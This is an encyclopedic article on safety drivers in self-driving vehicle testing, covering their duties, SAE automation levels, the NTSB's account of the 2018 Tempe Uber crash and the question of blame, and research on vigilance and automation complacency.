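# Safety Drivers in the Road Testing of Self-Driving Vehicles

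## What a safety driver does and why testing uses one

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test vehicle, watches the road and the driving system, and takes over when needed. Companies also call this person a test operator, vehicle operator or autonomous specialist. Developers usually begin testing on public roads with a safety driver and remove the driver only when they judge the system ready. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developer Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator at the wheel.

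In late 2026 some fleets, including Waymo's, carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Testing still generally starts with a safety driver when the company, city or vehicle model is new. The developer Nuro, for instance, had one in each of its Lucid Gravity robotaxis from December 2025 until it began driverless tests near San Francisco in November 2026, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026).

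### An ordinary test drive

A safety driver's work starts before the car moves. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends a pre-drive routine in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). In this routine, support staff confirm that any new software has passed its tests. They brief the crew on changes since its last drive, the system's known limitations, the route, the road conditions and the weather. The crew then walks round the vehicle, checks the tyres and lights, and makes sure the sensors are clean and firmly mounted.

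The driving system steers, accelerates, brakes, detects other road users and plans each manoeuvre, while the safety driver stays ready to take over all of these tasks. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* describes safety drivers in 2018 keeping their fingers cupped lightly round the steering wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. A colleague in the passenger seat typically watches the computing system on a laptop and annotates the drive. The consortium recommends a crew of two, at least in early testing, so that the driver can focus only on safety, but some companies send safety drivers out alone.

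A safety driver watches both the traffic and the vehicle, checking whether the vehicle is behaving as it should. In *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023), 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies said they had to judge continually how risky the scene was and whether the vehicle could handle it alone, and to take over before the danger arrived. This requires some ability to predict what the vehicle will do, and one driver needed about a year to get to know the car. Each software update makes some of this knowledge out of date, and another driver complained that engineers gave only a rough idea of what a new version would do.

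A takeover is physically simple. The driver brakes, presses the accelerator or turns the wheel. In the systems that 23 of the 26 had worked with, this shut off the automation and left the driver in control. Many takeovers are undramatic. In a hypothetical example from Schwall and colleagues, the vehicle slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk, and the operator sees that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In Futurism's *A Self-Driving Car’s Human Operator Says He Takes Over*, an operations lead at the start-up Drive.ai described taking over because passengers were getting impatient.

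The vehicle records what its sensors detected and how it was moving when the driver intervened. Under the consortium's routine, the crew reviews the drive with engineers after the trip. They cover whether the test met its objectives, what the system did unexpectedly, the traffic and weather, and every unplanned intervention and its outcome. A separate team reviews unusual events, and newly found limitations go into the next crew's briefing.

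### Terms and levels

A self-driving vehicle is driven by an *automated driving system*, or ADS. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) uses the standard definition, under which an ADS is hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task covers everything done in real time to drive the vehicle, from steering to planning a lane change, but not choosing the destination.

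An ADS's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to work. Waymo's domain near Phoenix in 2019 and 2020 included roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at any hour, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms.

*Supervised testing* means driving on public roads with the ADS engaged and a safety driver ready to take over. In *driverless testing*, the ADS is engaged and nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, although an employee may ride as a passenger.

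A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving, whether the safety driver or the system starts it. The word has a wide and a narrow sense, which matters when comparing published counts. Schwall and colleagues count every switch, including those made for convenience, and note that only a tiny fraction are related to safety. Under the Californian testing rules quoted by the consortium, a switch counts only when the technology has failed or when safe operation requires the driver to take over immediately. The consortium found the word so loose that it stopped using it after explaining it.

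During testing, people supervise systems that are designed to need no supervision. The levels of driving automation in SAE International's *J3016* (2018, revised 2021) explain why. Each level divides the work differently between person and machine. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and respond to whatever the system misses. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task, and the person may stop watching but must take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the ADS also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, so no one has to respond.

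Most of these vehicles are meant to operate at Level 4, but during testing the developer does not yet know whether the ADS works as designed, and in particular whether it will detect its own failures. A safety driver therefore has to supervise constantly, as a Level 2 driver does, and cannot wait for a request to take over, as a Level 3 user may.

The vehicle still has its Level 4 label. SAE's levels describe what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, and SAE calls it incorrect to reclassify a test vehicle as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. The label therefore doesn't show how well the system performs today or how much the person in the seat has to do. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the levels reflect an engineer's view and proposes categories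 based on the responsibilities of the person in the car. According to *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), companies have exploited a "Level 2 loophole" to escape oversight, running what are really autonomous test platforms under the lower label. SAE's wording supports part of that complaint, since it bases the level on the intended design regardless of whether someone supervises, although the manufacturer is the one who states that intention.

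### Who is not a safety driver

The British Standards Institution (BSI) gives perhaps the fullest short definition of the role. BSI's *Safety driver* (2023) defines a safety driver as a person at the controls inside an automated vehicle during development, tests or trials. The driver observes the surroundings, keeps the system within its operational design domain, recognises difficult situations, notices when the vehicle departs from expected behaviour, and is ready and able to drive when safety requires it. The driver must do all this in accordance with the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. BSI's first version, from January 2020, mentioned neither the design domain nor the safety case. Adding them made the driver part of a planned arrangement, responsible for enforcing limits as well as spotting hazards. FAME's *Safety driver*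 (2025), a European glossary entry, adopts the 2023 wording.

Three other roles resemble the safety driver's. The closest is that of a customer using driver assistance in a private car. This customer also supervises automation that steers and controls speed, and Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* identifies the same key to safety, the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively. But the safety driver is an employee or contractor with special training, a test plan and a duty to report, and supervises a prototype that its developer expects to go wrong rather than a product on sale.

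Tesla calls its employee in a robotaxi a *safety monitor*. In Austin, this person usually sat in the passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. A monitor in that seat can watch the road as closely as any safety driver but cannot take over the driving, and so does not meet the BSI definition, which requires a person at the controls.

*Remote assistance* comes from outside the vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass something in its way. A remote assistant sends instructions to the vehicle when it needs advice, and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre itself, keeping control throughout. If the remote person steers and brakes, that is *remote driving*. Unlike a remote assistant, a safety driver is there for when the ADS should not keep control, which may well be when it has not detected any problem.

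### Two functions that can conflict

Safety drivers prevent harm during the drive and produce a record of failures that engineers use to improve the system. Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo's engineers analyse each disengagement and add it to a library of scenarios for testing later software. Drivers in the Chinese interviews were pleased when a fault they had reported disappeared within days. One was less satisfied because the car kept making the same mistake at the same intersection, however often the crew reported it.

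The two functions conflict when a driver has to decide when to take over. The longer the driver waits, the more engineers learn about what the vehicle would have done, but the less room there is to prevent a crash. Companies handle this differently. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the employer wanted staff to be less sensitive, so that the car's abnormal reaction could play out. Another driver's manager insisted that staff take over promptly and forbade anyone to test the car's limits. Argo AI, then developing self-driving technology for Ford, had a "no heroes" policy, and its president warned that bad things would happen if drivers allowed the car too much margin.

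In an emergency, these policies seem to have little influence. The interviewees said they would follow their intuition, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the automated decision might be right. That preference is reasonable for safety, but it makes a takeover weak evidence of a fault, because the car may have been handling the situation correctly.

Engineers can recover some of the missing information afterwards by *counterfactual simulation*, a computer reconstruction of what the vehicle would have done had the safety driver not intervened. This eases the conflict but does not remove it. A driver can take over early and engineers can simulate the rest of the event, but they must also assume how other people on the road would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues call their own simulations informative but not definitive.

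### The argument for having one

The case for supervised testing can be put in four steps.

1. A system under development will sometimes fail.
2. Some of its failures appear only on real roads.
3. Other road users should not bear the full consequences of those failures.
4. A person who can intervene reduces the consequences.

The developer should therefore keep such a person at the controls until there is good evidence that the system can do without.

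Hardly anyone disputes that prototypes fail, and the consortium wants test drivers to expect failures. The need for real roads is less obvious, since developers can also use simulation and closed tracks. Schwall and colleagues consider all three necessary and value public roads because they provide some of the most direct measures of performance. Carmakers have long tested new models on public roads for similar reasons. A speaker quoted in the Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* makes this comparison but notes that in traditional road tests a trained human controlled the steering, throttle and brakes, whereas an ADS test evaluates the system's control of those functions.

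The safety driver should therefore be the last of several safeguards. The consortium wants developers to evaluate an automated driving system through component tests, simulation and track tests before it reaches a public road. SAE International's *J3018* (2020), which gives guidance on road testing with safety drivers, likewise assumes that the prototype has already been through a recognised development process. Finding failures that a track test could expose does not justify testing on public roads.

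The argument about other road users is a moral one: pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part in a test and gain little from it directly. But supervision shifts some of the burden onto the safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and may also take the blame. Chu and colleagues conclude that safety drivers are made to bear risks that arise further up the industry, and eight of their interviewees said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal.

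Schwall and colleagues argue that a person who can intervene reduces harm compared with running the same immature vehicle without an operator, which is hard to deny. But a supervised prototype is not necessarily as safe as an ordinary car with an ordinary driver, and other road users might care more about that comparison.

A safety driver can prevent a crash only by intervening in time. *Takeover time* runs from a warning or a visible hazard to the moment the driver has effective control. This must be shorter than the time between the first sign of trouble and the last point at which braking or steering would still help. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres every second, so if the driver needs two seconds to take over, the car covers about 40 metres first. A driver who is looking elsewhere cannot start reacting to a visible hazard until they look back.

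Staying vigilant may get harder as the technology improves. The consortium itself observes that when failures become rarer, test drivers must stay alert for longer stretches between them. Safety drivers' own accounts are more encouraging, since 24 of the 26 studied in China said that supervising demanded much more attention than driving. But they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been unwilling to admit to lapses. Self-reports also cannot establish whether safety drivers will intervene in time. In March 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, did not intervene in time to prevent it from striking and killing a pedestrian.

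## The Tempe crash of 2018: a safety driver who was not watching

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system had been in control for about 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the vehicle and spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

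The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the vehicle's logs, video from inside the cabin and measurements from the scene. The agency looks for causes to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame or legal liability.

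### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from a wide median on the left, where there was no crosswalk. The Volvo was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph. The table gives the NTSB's timings. "Other" was the system's label for an object it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
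|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No predicted path; not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
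| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the Volvo's path; steering round it no longer possible; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system starts a gradual slowdown |
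| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency because the system was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Radar first detected Herzberg when the Volvo was about 107 metres away, early enough to avoid hitting her, and the system tracked her until the impact. But it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

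The software predicted an object's path from its class and its *tracking history*, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the likely goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new.

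The software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded the tracking history that showed her moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software still mispredicted her path because of the goal it assigned to that class. It classified her as a vehicle 3.9 seconds before impact and as a bicycle at 2.5 seconds, and both times it predicted that she would continue along the lane next to the Volvo's. Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped only if the classification had stayed the same, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing and could predict a crossing only from continuous tracking.

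Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of the block, but it had not designed its software to anticipate this. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for pedestrians.

### Why so much depended on the driver

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system recognised an emergency, it began a one-second period that Uber called *action suppression*. It held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this period began.

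If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and would not brake hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was less than four metres from Herzberg and it was too late for anyone to act on it.

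Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry. The fleet had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test vehicle, although the NTSB does not say that needless braking caused any of these. The agency accepted that a short delay could make technical sense in a prototype. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left fewer safeguards if the driver did not react.

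The system's late recognition of the emergency was a larger failure than its one-second suppression of braking. The suppression probably did not decide whether the Volvo would hit Herzberg, because only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency, and under Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum. Braking at once, without those limits, would have made the impact slower and perhaps survivable.

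The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, calls the vehicle operator the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber expected this person to recognise the hazard, judge that a collision was imminent and take over, without any signal that the system had also detected an emergency.

As another safeguard, the standard Volvo XC90 came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber left these on when a person was driving but switched them off whenever its own system was engaged. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

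Volvo later simulated how its equipment would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. Uber's car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

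### Where Vasquez was looking

Vasquez, then 44, had worked for Uber since June 2017, had completed a three-week training programme and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The company had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue or impairment, although nobody tested her for drugs after the crash.

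On the final trip the Volvo spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes of that moving time, or 34 percent. Her longest downward look, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first of her two laps. In the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, just before radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left.

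Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that safety drivers used to report unusual events. The tablet's log contradicts this, showing that she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes and that nothing on it had needed a response. Cabin video shows her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before the trip, and records from a streaming service show her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The NTSB concluded from this evidence that she was watching her personal phone. The camera did not show the phone's screen, so her lawyers could later dispute this conclusion.

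The agency called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when people come to expect a system to work (see the next section). Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but it does not fully describe what she did. The show was already playing before she reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive.

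### How much time an attentive driver had

NTSB investigators who visited the scene at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video the police had released from a forward-facing camera. Herzberg becomes visible in that video only about two seconds before impact, which made the crash look almost unavoidable. In a police test, an officer drove the same Volvo towards a colleague in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and saw her when the car was 194 metres from the point of impact. She was easier to spot because the officer was driving at only 5 mph and was looking for her, but a separate analysis of sight lines found nothing that would have blocked Vasquez's view at any time in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

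Even with a clear view, a driver might not have looked in the right place. The Volvo was still coming round a bend 5.6 seconds before impact, and drivers on a bend seldom scan beyond their own lanes. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

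If anything, this estimate is cautious. The agency seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left at full speed, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Stopping from 44 mph at the rate measured on that road takes about 21 metres, so a driver on the straight would have had closer to 2.6 seconds before having to brake. Volvo's simulations also show that the car did not need to stop completely.

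However, the estimate is based on an ordinary driver. A safety driver also has to judge whether the car will respond by itself, and waiting to find out uses up the few seconds available for braking. Two seconds would probably have been enough for someone ready to brake on sight, but not for someone who gave the software a moment to react. The difference did not matter for Vasquez, who had only one second left when she looked up.

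### How Uber ran its test programme

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its drivers or guarding against their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

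Uber had used the usual crew of two, a driver and a note-taker in the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber said the new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to handle alongside driving, and that the change let it run more vehicles. Vasquez began her training in the passenger seat and switched to working alone on 25 October.

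The tablet simplified the task, but the driver now had to look away from the road briefly to use it. The change also removed a second person watching the road and, as the NTSB notes, a reminder of what the driver was there to do. Losing that reminder may have mattered more in Tempe. A colleague might not have spotted Herzberg in time, but it seems very unlikely that Vasquez would have streamed a television show for 39 minutes beside one.

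Cabin cameras could have partly replaced the colleague if managers had reviewed the video regularly. Uber said that managers made spot checks but could not document how often. It admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones during these checks. Uber's rules classed this as a critical offence that led to dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of the drivers and retrained the rest. These cases show that managers knew about the problem before Herzberg died, but not how common phone use was, since the total number of checks is unknown.

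The division had more than 1,000 employees, including 254 safety drivers in Tempe, but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in the field. Uber did little to enforce its written rules. For example, its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez had never taken one, and her supervisor, who came to the scene, did not ask her to.

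In a statement attached to the NTSB report, Bruce Landsberg, then the agency's vice chairman, argued that managers had become complacent too, and that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. Uber said it made the change for efficiency, which is compatible with his argument. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle, a record that would have looked reassuring. But that record was partly the result of drivers intervening in time, and for most of the period each driver had a colleague in the next seat.

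### What Uber changed, and the end of the programme

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state a week later, and in May Uber closed its Tempe operation. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The table compares Uber's practice before and after the crash, as the NTSB describes it.

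| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the vehicle | One | Two, with the passenger taking notes and acting as a second monitor |
| Monitoring of the driver | Cabin video, rarely reviewed | Live gaze monitoring; a chime after several seconds of looking away and a report to a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
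| Braking in an emergency | Suppressed for one second; no hard braking only to soften a crash | Immediate, even if only to soften a crash |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On in both modes |
| Tracking history | Ignored when the class changed | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | May have a goal of crossing |

Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. Its engineers simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result shows that Uber had fixed this fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar situations, because the engineers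 already knew what the earlier version had got wrong.

Few of these changes needed a technical breakthrough. Uber had used two-person crews until a few months before the crash and already had cameras in its cabins. It fixed the radar conflict by moving its radars to another frequency, and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority in braking. This suggests that the incompatibility had been a reason to delay testing on public roads rather than to test without the Volvo safeguards. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after ending action suppression, but that change was easier to make than it would have been in Tempe because the cars were now driving at 25 mph instead of 45.

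The NTSB regarded the changes as a real shift in Uber's approach to safety. Sumwalt (2019), the agency's chairman, acknowledged the improvements in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, but said the agency remained concerned about the many other developers doing similar testing. Uber had expected to need until about 2024 to put a full safety management system in place, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora Innovation, another developer, in December 2020.

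### The criminal case

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, and prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against the company. On 15 September 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, the charge carried at least one year in prison.

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez avoided a trial by pleading guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

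Her lawyers disputed which phone she had been looking at. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work phone on her right knee, which displayed a messaging program that Uber's employees used. This is not what she had told investigators, and on either account she was not watching the road. The difference affects Uber's share of the responsibility, because a driver who looks away to follow her employer's messages is distracted partly by the job, whereas one who watches a television show is not. Because of the plea, no jury decided which phone she was looking at.

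At the sentencing hearing, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame. He said a crash was bound to happen once the company had put her in the vehicle without a second employee.

### Who should take the blame

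*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes the best-known argument that blame in such cases tends to fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named the idea after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

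Her main examples predate self-driving cars. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and the operators made the accident worse by acting on misleading readings. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they could have saved. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned the known sensor fault far down the page.

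Elish allows for exceptions. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had identified a software error. She suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and people want an explanation before investigators have one.

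Tempe fits this pattern in some respects. Within days, television stations were repeatedly showing video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. The police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. Elish wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone, and Vasquez became the only person to face a criminal charge, as one would expect from Elish's argument.

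Vasquez's conduct fits less well, because the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying to do their jobs with confusing information, while she was not doing hers. She had a clear view, working controls and a rule against using a phone, and Uber had trained her to keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That would be unreasonable if her task had been to react to the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but her task was to watch the road, and a driver who was watching would have had at least two seconds to respond. The prosecutor's argument is therefore sound as far as it goes, since Vasquez had a clear duty, could have carried it out and did not.

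Vasquez's fault does not excuse Uber's. MIT Technology Review, discussing Elish's work, distinguishes between who deserves the blame and who gets it. The NTSB's findings point to both the driver and the company, but the consequences were uneven. Uber paid a settlement and lost its Arizona programme, but only Vasquez was prosecuted, and no court examined the decisions to remove the second person or to leave the cabin video mostly unwatched. Elish's argument is a weak defence of what Vasquez did, but it describes this imbalance well.

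The imbalance comes partly from how supervised testing works. The driver's job is to catch whatever the software misses, so almost any serious crash the software causes will also look like the driver's failure, even when the driver's lapse was foreseeable. Uber had good reason to foresee this lapse because it had already caught 18 of its drivers using their phones.

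## Experiments on people who supervise reliable automation

Supervised testing depends on a person staying ready for a failure that may not come for hours. A safety driver may not be looking at the road, as in Tempe, or may be looking but not realize that the car is about to mishandle what lies ahead. The driver may also fall asleep, or see the danger but respond too late or do the wrong thing. Researchers have studied all four problems, though nearly always with ordinary drivers or other volunteers rather than professional safety drivers.

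### Not looking

The research began with a problem among British airmen in the Second World War, who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay and missed more signals the longer they watched. The men had extensive training and obviously wanted to do well, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth developed his clock test at the request of the Royal Air Force and published it in 1948. Military personnel watched a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments with other tasks found the same decline, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. At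 least half of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

Driving through a city is far more varied than watching a dial, and the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed some signals throughout. In another, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. A busy street may therefore help a safety driver stay attentive, but it can't be relied on to do so.

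The findings on rare signals are more consistent. People detect a smaller share of signals, and detect them more slowly, when the signals are infrequent and irregular, as the failures of a maturing driving system are. The review also reports that detection often declines because people learn how rare signals are and start to want stronger evidence before reporting one, not because they become less able to see them. If safety drivers do the same, they will still see the car's odd behaviour but will wait longer before deciding that they need to take over.

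People who supervise a machine have a further reason to look away because the machine is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this impairs performance. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

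After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability, an effect called *automation complacency*. The constant condition included a consistently unreliable system, so people may relax because a system is predictable, and not only because it is reliable.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is encouraging for safety drivers, who have no steering to do, and it is a reason not to give them a second job, as Uber did with its tablet. But the sessions were short, and failures came often enough to measure within half an hour, whereas a safety driver may go for days without a dangerous failure.

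Google saw something similar on real roads in 2012, when its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees from outside the project. The employees promised in writing to watch the road at all times and knew that cabin cameras were filming them. Google later reported that they came to trust the cars very quickly and that some stopped paying attention. One man turned round to search the back seat for a phone charger while his car was travelling at 65 mph.

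Google gave up on a product that would rely on customers to take over, and set out to build vehicles that would need no human driver. Its account describes incidents but gives no rates, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was. It does show that some people failed to stay attentive even though they had promised to and were being filmed. The decision applied to the finished product, and Google continued testing with trained staff at the wheel. Waymo (2020) lists a fatigue management programme for its vehicle operators among its safety practices.

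### Looking without understanding

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at Volvo Cars, suggests that keeping drivers' eyes on the road is less of a solution than it seems. The researchers put 106 drivers through three test-track experiments on supervising highly reliable automation. In the two most relevant here, 76 people supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A person in the back seat played the part of the automation, a method called *Wizard of Oz*.

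At the end of the half-hour, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. Participants could have glimpsed the object from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then hid it again. Once it reappeared, they had about three seconds to act. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

The researchers had told the participants that the system could not handle objects in the lane and that they had to supervise it continuously. Of the 76 participants, 60 had also received classroom training. The dashboard showed a reminder whenever a participant looked away too long or too often. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) hit the object.

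Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of these drives to time each person's actions. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. The object made little difference. Eight of the 30 people who met the inflatable car hit it, as did 13 of the 46 who met the bag, so it seems unlikely that people crashed because they thought a bag was harmless.

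Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. The drivers with the requirement also did not start steering significantly earlier.

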